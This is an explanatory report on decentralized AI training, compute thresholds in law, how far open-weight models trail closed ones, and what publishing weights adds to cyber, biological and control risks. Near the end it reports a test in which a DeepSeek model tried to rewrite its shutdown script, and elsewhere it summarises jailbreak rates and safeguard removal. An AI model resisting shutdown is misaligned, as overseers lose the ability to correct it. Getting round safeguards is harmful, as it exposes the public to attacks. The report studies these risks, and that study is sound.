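Two later runs went further than Covenant-72B in some respects, but neither used as much compute. Orion-100B had more parameters, and its developer, Macrocosmos, presented it as the largest distributed training run over the open internet. But Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money, after processing only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The run used chips in five American data centres and was not yet open to outsiders, so it counts here as distributed training by one developer. Cruz's *Orion-100B* lists open participation as a later stage of the project.

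Orion-100B made it cheaper to take part in training, which addressed a weakness in Covenant-72B. Each Covenant participant held a complete copy of the model, so each needed eight large chips. Renting them cost about $50 an hour, so almost nobody could join, as Cruz complains. Orion split the model's layers among machines, so each needed only one older chip, at $1.25 an hour. The machines had to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, but Macrocosmos compressed these 64-fold and reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre.

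Pluralis-8B used the same approach with machines that actually belonged to other people. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The run was 63% as efficient as a data centre. No contributor held more than one slice of the 8.6-billion-parameter model, so none could leave with a working copy. The developers hope this will let contributors own a model together and earn money from it. However, Pluralis saved the run's progress on its own servers and operated the program that admitted new machines.

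Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network, and the remaining participants announced a much larger run, with a trillion parameters, for May, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). BlockEden sells services to blockchain developers, but even its enthusiastic article warns that most of the relevant research covers models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The announcement is evidence of ambition, but a finished model with a published token count would be a better test of progress.

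### Will these networks reach the frontier?

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop decentralized training runs. Developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic, and there are enough of them that some could fail without making bandwidth a barrier. Collecting enough chips is harder. In December 2025, the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs.

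But decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

To judge whether such growth can last, Epoch AI looked at two networks to which large numbers of people contributed computers. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, which is useful for developing drugs. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A network that fast could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution against this direct conversion because training a model is a very different workload from simulating proteins.

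Bitcoin pays its participants, and its network is much bigger, with equipment worth about $30 billion. Bitcoin machines can't train AI, but the same money would buy an AI data centre that uses about a gigawatt and could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that the current pace of growth could last another three to six years. Catching up would therefore take growth near the top of that range. Epoch AI concludes that these networks won't catch up this decade, and adds that wasted computation would leave them behind even with the same number of chips.

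The developers are more hopeful. Avraham and colleagues describe their system as a path to open-source training at the frontier. Cruz expects scattered hardware to become cheaper than data centres, partly because owners of older or idle chips will accept low prices. Cruz also recalls a leading researcher comparing the effort to fighting gravity. Prime Intellect, which organized INTELLECT-1, aimed to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of 2025, but it trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

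Money seems to matter more here than engineering. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised a combined $145 million or so, roughly half a percent of what Bitcoin's equipment is worth. Low prices for old chips would help close that gap, but if the new methods are cheaper, large companies can adopt them too. The networks could still matter without reaching the frontier. Epoch AI expects them not to fall very far behind, since better algorithms and hardware keep making a given level of ability cheaper to reach.

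### Why governments regulate compute

Chips are the easiest input to an AI model to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large stocks of chips are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, use as much power as tens of thousands of homes and show up in satellite images. Chips are excludable because whoever has one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and look up how fast they are. Finally, only a few companies can make them.

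Control over compute has limits. Some data centres could be hidden underground or inside other industrial buildings. Even when officials find one, they can't tell from outside whether it is training models, or which ones. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a narrow model with dangerous abilities, such as one for biology, may need little compute. For these reasons they treat control over compute as one part of regulation, alongside rules on how people use AI.

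The simplest way to use compute in law is to set a training threshold above which developers take on legal duties. A developer can estimate a run's total compute before it starts, with the same multiplication as for Covenant-72B. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Rahman. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models above 10²⁶ FLOP to be open about their safety practices and report incidents. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

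FLOP are only a rough proxy for danger, and they become a worse one as better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute. But officials can use them to identify the few companies to look at before anyone has a model to test.

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European compute threshold and a two-hundredth of the Californian one. If decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass the European threshold in spring 2027 and the Californian one around the end of that year, several years before they could reach the frontier. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore less reassuring for regulators than it sounds, unless lawmakers raise the thresholds as the frontier advances.

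### Runs that nobody can find or stop

Regulators can lose control of training if a single developer hides a run, or if many owners conduct one in public with nobody in charge.

Rahman's modelling study found that large training runs on small, scattered clusters would be feasible at extra cost. Rahman therefore recommends combining several countermeasures. Owners would report every AI chip they buy, transfer or retire to a registry, and the chips would have a built-in way of confirming their location. Rules on which clusters to register would be based on memory as well as speed. Scattered training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which gives anyone checking the registry more to notice.

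Whistleblower programmes would reward and protect employees who report illegal runs. Operating many sites takes many staff, any of whom might report the run. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, and financial investigators could look for large purchases of chips. Rahman rates the registry and the whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but less effective against governments. The registry would also take years to cover all chips properly, because most of those in use today lack the necessary hardware. Rahman recommends neither capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, nor monitoring internet traffic, which would probably achieve little.

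These measures do less about a public network like Covenant-72B, whose developers announced the run, recorded participation on a blockchain and published the results. A government that wanted to stop the run would have known about it from the start, but would have had to decide whom to order to stop. Asking a few participants to leave would not have been enough, because others were waiting to take their places. The validator and Cloudflare, the only storage provider, were better targets because every participant depended on them.

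A true peer-to-peer network would have no such targets. Kryś and colleagues worry most about this case because people might both train and run models on such a network. Officials who discovered that a model was helping criminals, or acting against its users' intentions, would have no company to contact or data centre to disconnect. Developers of decentralized AI acknowledge this problem, which some call "no off-switch", but have no clear solution.

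Splitting the model among contributors, as in Pluralis-8B, reduces the danger of theft compared with giving every participant a full copy, because a criminal who joins the network gets only a useless slice. But if nobody has the complete weights, safety researchers can't examine them independently, and contributors who want to stop the model have to persuade enough of the others to disconnect.

For now, the weakness of these models limits both misuse and loss of control. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized training by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. A network that produces something like Llama 2 adds very little, because better models are already free to download. Decentralized training would add more risk if companies stopped publishing their weights and decentralized networks became the main source of open models. Governments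 might then want a way to stop a training run, which would be much easier to build into the design beforehand than to add later.

### One owner with many sites

Large companies spread their training because the biggest clusters need more electricity than most places can supply. By the end of the decade, companies expect to want as much as 10 gigawatts for a single cluster, more than the largest American power plant can produce. Epoch AI therefore worked out how one company could train a model across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity.

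The sites would be connected by 4,800 kilometres of private optical fibre, with far more capacity than any internet connection, so the company would not need DiLoCo and could average the gradients after every step, as is usual. The run would total about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training, and exchanging gradients would add at most five days to 100 days of training. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Google has already split training among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested doing so between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

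Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large site while they can get enough power for one, because many sites mean more permits and more equipment that can fail. But a power shortage in any one place probably won't slow the largest developers much, since they can spread the work over several sites. The electricity grid is therefore probably less able to restrain a race between them than some people expected.

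Spreading a training run over several sites owned by one company does little to make it harder to stop. Each site would still be enormous and easy to find, and the company could switch off all of them. This arrangement doesn't reduce the concentration of power and may well increase it, because only a company with tens of billions of dollars can build such a network. Kryś and colleagues expect it to reinforce the dominance of the largest firms.

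The main argument for spreading compute among many owners is that it could weaken that dominance. People who own a model together don't depend on a company that can raise its prices or cut them off. They might also be able to train on data whose owners won't give it to a large company, such as private conversations or recordings from cars, because the data could stay where it is. A model with a thousandth of the frontier's compute may protect people from losing access to AI altogether, but it is a weak check on companies whose systems are far more capable.

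### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. The largest data centres, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, each had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. Compute is therefore already quite spread out across sites. Epoch AI also suggests that a large share of it may be idle for long periods.

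Computing power is much more concentrated by owner than by site, because one company can own dozens of sites. Sastry and colleagues note that a few large providers dominate cloud computing, and that a relatively small number of data centres hold much of the compute for frontier models. The two countries with roughly 90% of the compute behind leading AI systems can also regulate or requisition most of it. Idle chips don't reduce this concentration by themselves, since their owners decide whether to lend them.

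Renting makes the number of independent owners look larger than it is. A Covenant-72B participant who rented eight chips from a cloud company could take part only as long as that company allowed it. The run's 70 participants were network identities, which can pass from one operator to another, so Lidin and colleagues call the number a minimum. The number of separate companies that owned the hardware may still have been smaller than 70. If one cloud provider had banned the work, several participants might have dropped out at once in a common-cause failure.

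The supply chain is even narrower. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. Those shares will have shifted since, and Google and Amazon now also have many chips of their own design. But a volunteer network buys from mostly the same suppliers as everyone else, so spreading ownership of the chips doesn't remove this bottleneck. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful even if decentralized training succeeds.

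The same bottleneck could let a government stop a reckless developer or cripple a political opponent. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of their own proposals. They recommend exempting small amounts of compute from controls, limiting controls to dangers serious enough to justify acting in advance, and putting procedural safeguards on every power given to officials. One mechanism they discuss would require several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no single government or company could decide alone to use or withhold the chips.

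## Open-weight releases and their distance from the frontier

Most people who hold a capable AI model downloaded it from one of a few companies that train strong models and publish the weights. The other leading developers keep their models closed and sell access to them. How much a published model changes catastrophic risk depends partly on how far it trails the best closed models, a gap researchers usually express in months.

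### Releases from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August while watching for abuse. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original three months later, in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

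In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but many people already had the model. Within weeks of the leak, programmers had it running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 adapting the smallest version to follow instructions. Two American senators warned that criminals would use the model for fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody has publicly traced a disaster to the leak. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

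When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that he expected Meta's models to lead the industry from the following year. This looked plausible for a few weeks, while Epoch AI rated the model level with the best closed one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That ended in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meta never regained the lead. In April 2026 it offered a new model, Muse Spark, only as a hosted service, although *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture given that October (Lambert, 2026), lists Muse among the open-weight families.

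DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Investors feared that cheap open models would wipe out the leading companies' advantage and the demand for chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the market soon recovered, and claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The more lasting change was that the best open models, which had almost always come from Meta, now came from China, as Lambert (2026) observed a year later in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*.

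OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, after deliberately training it for harmful uses and judging that it stayed below the company's danger threshold. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model. On Epoch AI's general index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's small o3-mini had scored 142 in January, so the company kept its lead by releasing an open model about six months behind its own closed ones.

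In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, call it the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Chinese companies kept publishing stronger models: DeepSeek V4 in April, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview.

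More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. "Black October" followed, a wave of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the turbulence to come. The wave does not settle the matter, because people were also using closed models to hunt for flaws, many with the aim of fixing what they found.

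In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was about as good as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, at attacking three simulated computer networks.

The worst harms people feared from open-weight models have not happened so far. But their absence after the release of GPT-2 and LLaMA is poor evidence about the risks of models like K3.1 Pro, because those earlier models were far too weak to do most of what people now worry about.

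### How to measure the lag

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to take its score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score at least 337, had come out 64 days earlier, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open model appeared over the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

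The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open model, and then it drops. If a new open leader appears every k days and each is L days behind the frontier at release, the average lag is L + k/2. If L were 64 days and a new leader appeared every 60 days, the average lag would be 94 days. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore gives a shorter figure than averaging it over the whole period, even when both methods use the same scores.

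Both calculations are retrospective. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open model had reached that score, so nobody yet knew how long its lead would last.

How much more closed models can do depends on how fast they improve as well as on the lag in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If it doubled every three months instead, open models could stay 4.4 months behind while the ratio grew to about 2.8.

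### Why the estimates differ

Most published estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the frontier. Two of these estimates, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover only skill at attacking computer systems.

| Estimate | Tests | How the time was counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
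| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average over the scores that open models had reached since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average over every day from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | From the closed model's release to the open model's | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | From a trend fitted to METR's data | 4.4 months |
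| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | Back from October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Back from 3 December 2026 | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model |

Some of the differences come from the definition of catching up. In May, Epoch AI accounted for uncertainty in its scores by recalculating them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Epoch AI notes that requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher would have made the lag six months instead of four. The 2025 estimate was also lenient, and counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. The apparent rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, since Epoch AI gave a range of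 1.1 to 5.3 months for the earlier figure.

The two cyber estimates are closer than they appear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind Barry's figure. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Counting back from October gives a lag of six to seven months. But Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, and counting from then gives four to five months, well within AISI's range. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

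The choice of tests matters at least as much, as the results for GLM-5.2 show. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer such tests and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index.

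The gap is also wider on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, probably because developers train for the public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight companies have a particular incentive to train for them, because looking close to the frontier helps them raise money and win users. Part of the difference may come from faults in how the open models are hosted, which can lower their scores. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host these models so that the questions stay secret.

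Results on everyday work seem to match those of the private tests. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's jobs, the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks.

All the estimates count from the date a closed model becomes available, but its developer has it earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open models therefore lag the best existing models by more than the table shows, perhaps by several months more.

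Analysts also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before, measured from when a new kind of closed model appears. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 or 6 months to match the first reliable agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, depending on which closed model was the target. A pattern drawn from three eras is suggestive at best, and six months is more than half of 8.5. In February 2026, Lambert saw a steady gap of about six months and expected six to nine months to remain the norm. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag at release peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later falling as low as 2.2 months.

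Estimates of the lag can differ by a factor of two even for a single model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, exactly the time since the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But R1 still trailed o1-preview on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, and DeepSeek didn't catch up until it released an updated version in May 2025. Anyone planning around the lag should probably expect about half a year, but be prepared for it to be as short as two or three months.

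### What defenders can do with the lag

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model. Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software after Anthropic gave them access.

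Defenders had about four months if GLM-5.3 ended this head start, as Fasano and colleagues believe, and about seven if Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Fasano and colleagues' employer competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and has a commercial interest in stressing the danger. GLM-5.3 also scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, still below Mythos Preview's 165.

After someone finds a software flaw, somebody has to write a repair and users have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open-weight releases, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Large software companies may therefore benefit more from a few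 months' warning than the organizations that depend on their products. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities. A few months can be enough to repair a browser, but preparing for an engineered disease would take much longer.

The time to prepare ends when anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up all these options, as AISI points out, and users can strip out the safeguards. A company that waits can still publish later, which is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain.

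A released model can become less dangerous even though copies of it remain available permanently. GPT-2's weights are still available but no longer worry people, because both defences and other models have improved. A published hacking model should likewise become less useful as people repair the flaws it can find. But its holders can keep training it or give it better tools, so its abilities may increase after release.

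Since one release is enough, the first company to publish at a given level determines how long defenders have to prepare, however cautious the others are. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026 with a score of 323 on Raschka's index, 27 days after Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro with 337. Judging by general ability alone, keeping Ergo private would have given defenders no extra time. The same is true of most releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models and finds that only 23 beat every open model before them. Stopping the other 301 would not have delayed the spread of the strongest general abilities, though some of them may have been better at a particular dangerous task.

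### Many holders and few producers

Those 23 releases came from even fewer companies. Recently the open models closest to the frontier have come mainly from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, all Chinese companies. In February 2026, Lambert counted four substantial providers of closed models. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September, and open models held the next four.

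Having the weights of a strong model does not give anyone the means to train its successor. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about twelve times as much as Covenant-72B, the volunteer network's model, and about an eleventh as much as GPT-5, although Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148 and GPT-5 at 150. A company a few months behind the leaders can evidently get by with much less compute than they use, but it still needs far more than volunteers have gathered so far. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the European Union's compute threshold, so a threshold of this kind can fail to cover an open model that nearly matches a recent frontier system.

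Using these models is cheap by comparison. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many users pay a company to run an open model for them instead of holding the weights themselves. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A host can cut off its customers, just as OpenAI can, but they can switch to another host or, if they can afford the hardware, run the same model themselves.

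The producers also decide whether to release another model. Interconnects argues that the supply of open models depends entirely on which businesses can afford to give them away, and predicted in mid-2026 that the Chinese companies would be the first to run short of money, perhaps before the end of the year. If they stopped releasing models, everyone would keep the ones they already had, but the lag behind the frontier would grow until another company took over. Open weights currently protect people from losing access to AI, but a handful of companies determine whether open models can stay close to the frontier.

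## What publishing weights does to misuse, control and power

Marginal risk is the risk that something adds beyond what people could already do without it. The idea is as useful for judging open-weight releases as for judging decentralized training. Both sides of the open-weights debate now use it, but they disagree about what the comparison should include.

### How to work out marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step method for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second step is to estimate how large the risk would be without open models, since attackers would still have search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. The third is to list existing defences. The fourth is to look for evidence that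 open models make the threat worse, and the fifth is to look for ways defenders could adapt. The last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, so that critics can see what would change the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was too limited to show how much risk open models added.

The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is roughly *a* × *s* × *d*, where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* is the average damage when it does. Suppose 100 people a year attempt the attack and each has a 1% chance, so one succeeds on average. If a free model doubles both the number of people who try and their chance of success, four succeed on average, and the model's marginal risk is three extra successes a year. Most tests of AI models measure something related to *s*, usually in a simulation. They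 provide much less information about *a*, which depends on cost and motive, or about *d*.

### Cyberattacks

The risk of cyberattacks is already high, and some criminals get help from closed models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

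The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

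The second test used the simulated company network on which AISI had also tested GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a path to the goal, so success there is only weak evidence that a model could attack a power company whose staff are watching for intruders.

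The comparison with American models also understates what Kimi K3 added for criminals. To measure full ability, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from the American models, even though it was weaker.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety, tested this willingness to help in GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the tasks in dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Fasano and colleagues later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude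 models. This comparison favors their employer, Anthropic, which makes Claude. Such tests indicate how easily a casual user can get a model to help, though the help may be poor. They matter less for skilled attackers, who can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

Epoch AI's October experiment, in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, came closer to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most two days and about $1,000 of computing to build, and a victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. No provider's safeguards intervened. However, the whole Firefox experiment cost more than $100,000, and GLM-5.3 failed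 against Chrome after the researchers had spent about as much again.

Closed models could already do this. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs and, without access to the source code, from 8 of 21 Windows repairs. The two Firefox results can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counted individual repairs and Epoch AI counted whole releases. But Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore probably did more to increase the number of people able to make such attacks than to improve the best attackers' chances.

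Browser makers can respond quickly. They can keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

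These experiments are good evidence that open models add to the risk of ordinary cybercrime. To kill people on a large scale, an attacker would also have to disable services that people need to survive, and keep them disabled for longer than backups last. None of the three experiments measured whether an attacker could do this. Breaking into many computers cheaply could be one part of such an attack, so the results are a reason for more concern, but they don't show how likely the attack is.

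### Biological weapons

Attempts to use biological weapons are rare, but one success could kill millions of people, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes a long time. Small changes in the odds of success therefore matter a great deal. To use invented figures, suppose there is one serious attempt a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and a model that doubled the chance of success would add another 1,000. No trial could directly observe such a small change in the odds, so researchers test people on parts of the work and look for uplift, which is how much better they perform with an AI model and the internet than with the internet alone.

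Language models help novices a lot on written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. They still did worse than the models alone, which suggests that many of them didn't know when to trust the models' answers.

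The laboratory results are much weaker. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on harmless tasks that resembled stages of a virology project. They estimated that the models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even slightly reduced success. Incorrect advice from the models delayed some participants. A smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues also found no significant effect, but its ten participants were too few to detect anything but a very large one.

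Experts may be the more important group because they already have the practical skills that novices lack. In a trial that Anthropic described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned for a catastrophic scenario. Those who could use the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, which would be the most informative kind.

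This evidence is against the claim that today's open models let anybody make a biological weapon, but it does not show that the newest ones are safe. Hong and colleagues' participants used models from mid-2025, and open models have improved greatly since then. Most of the trials also used closed models, sometimes with safeguards. RAND's 2024 study of attack planning, for example, found no significant uplift, but refusals hindered its participants. Someone who has the weights of an equally capable open model can avoid such refusals, so trials with safeguards may understate the effect of publishing weights.

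### Copies that their developer cannot correct

Publishing weights also affects loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, evaluated a DeepSeek model in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The guardrails are filters on DeepSeek's servers, so a downloaded copy runs without them.

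Trying to rewrite a script in a test is far from escaping human control, and whoever runs a copy can still switch off the machine. But a developer that discovers such a fault can correct only the model on its own servers. Every copy of a release also starts with the same faults, so a million copies could misbehave in similar circumstances, a common-cause failure, although some users will have altered their copies for better or worse.

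On the other hand, many more people can look for the faults. A customer of a closed model can only send it requests and read the answers. Researchers with the weights can examine the calculations inside the model, change them and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, needs access to weights. A company could get part of this benefit by sharing weights privately with selected researchers, but those researchers would depend on the company's goodwill, and most others could not check their results.

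### Making open models harder to misuse

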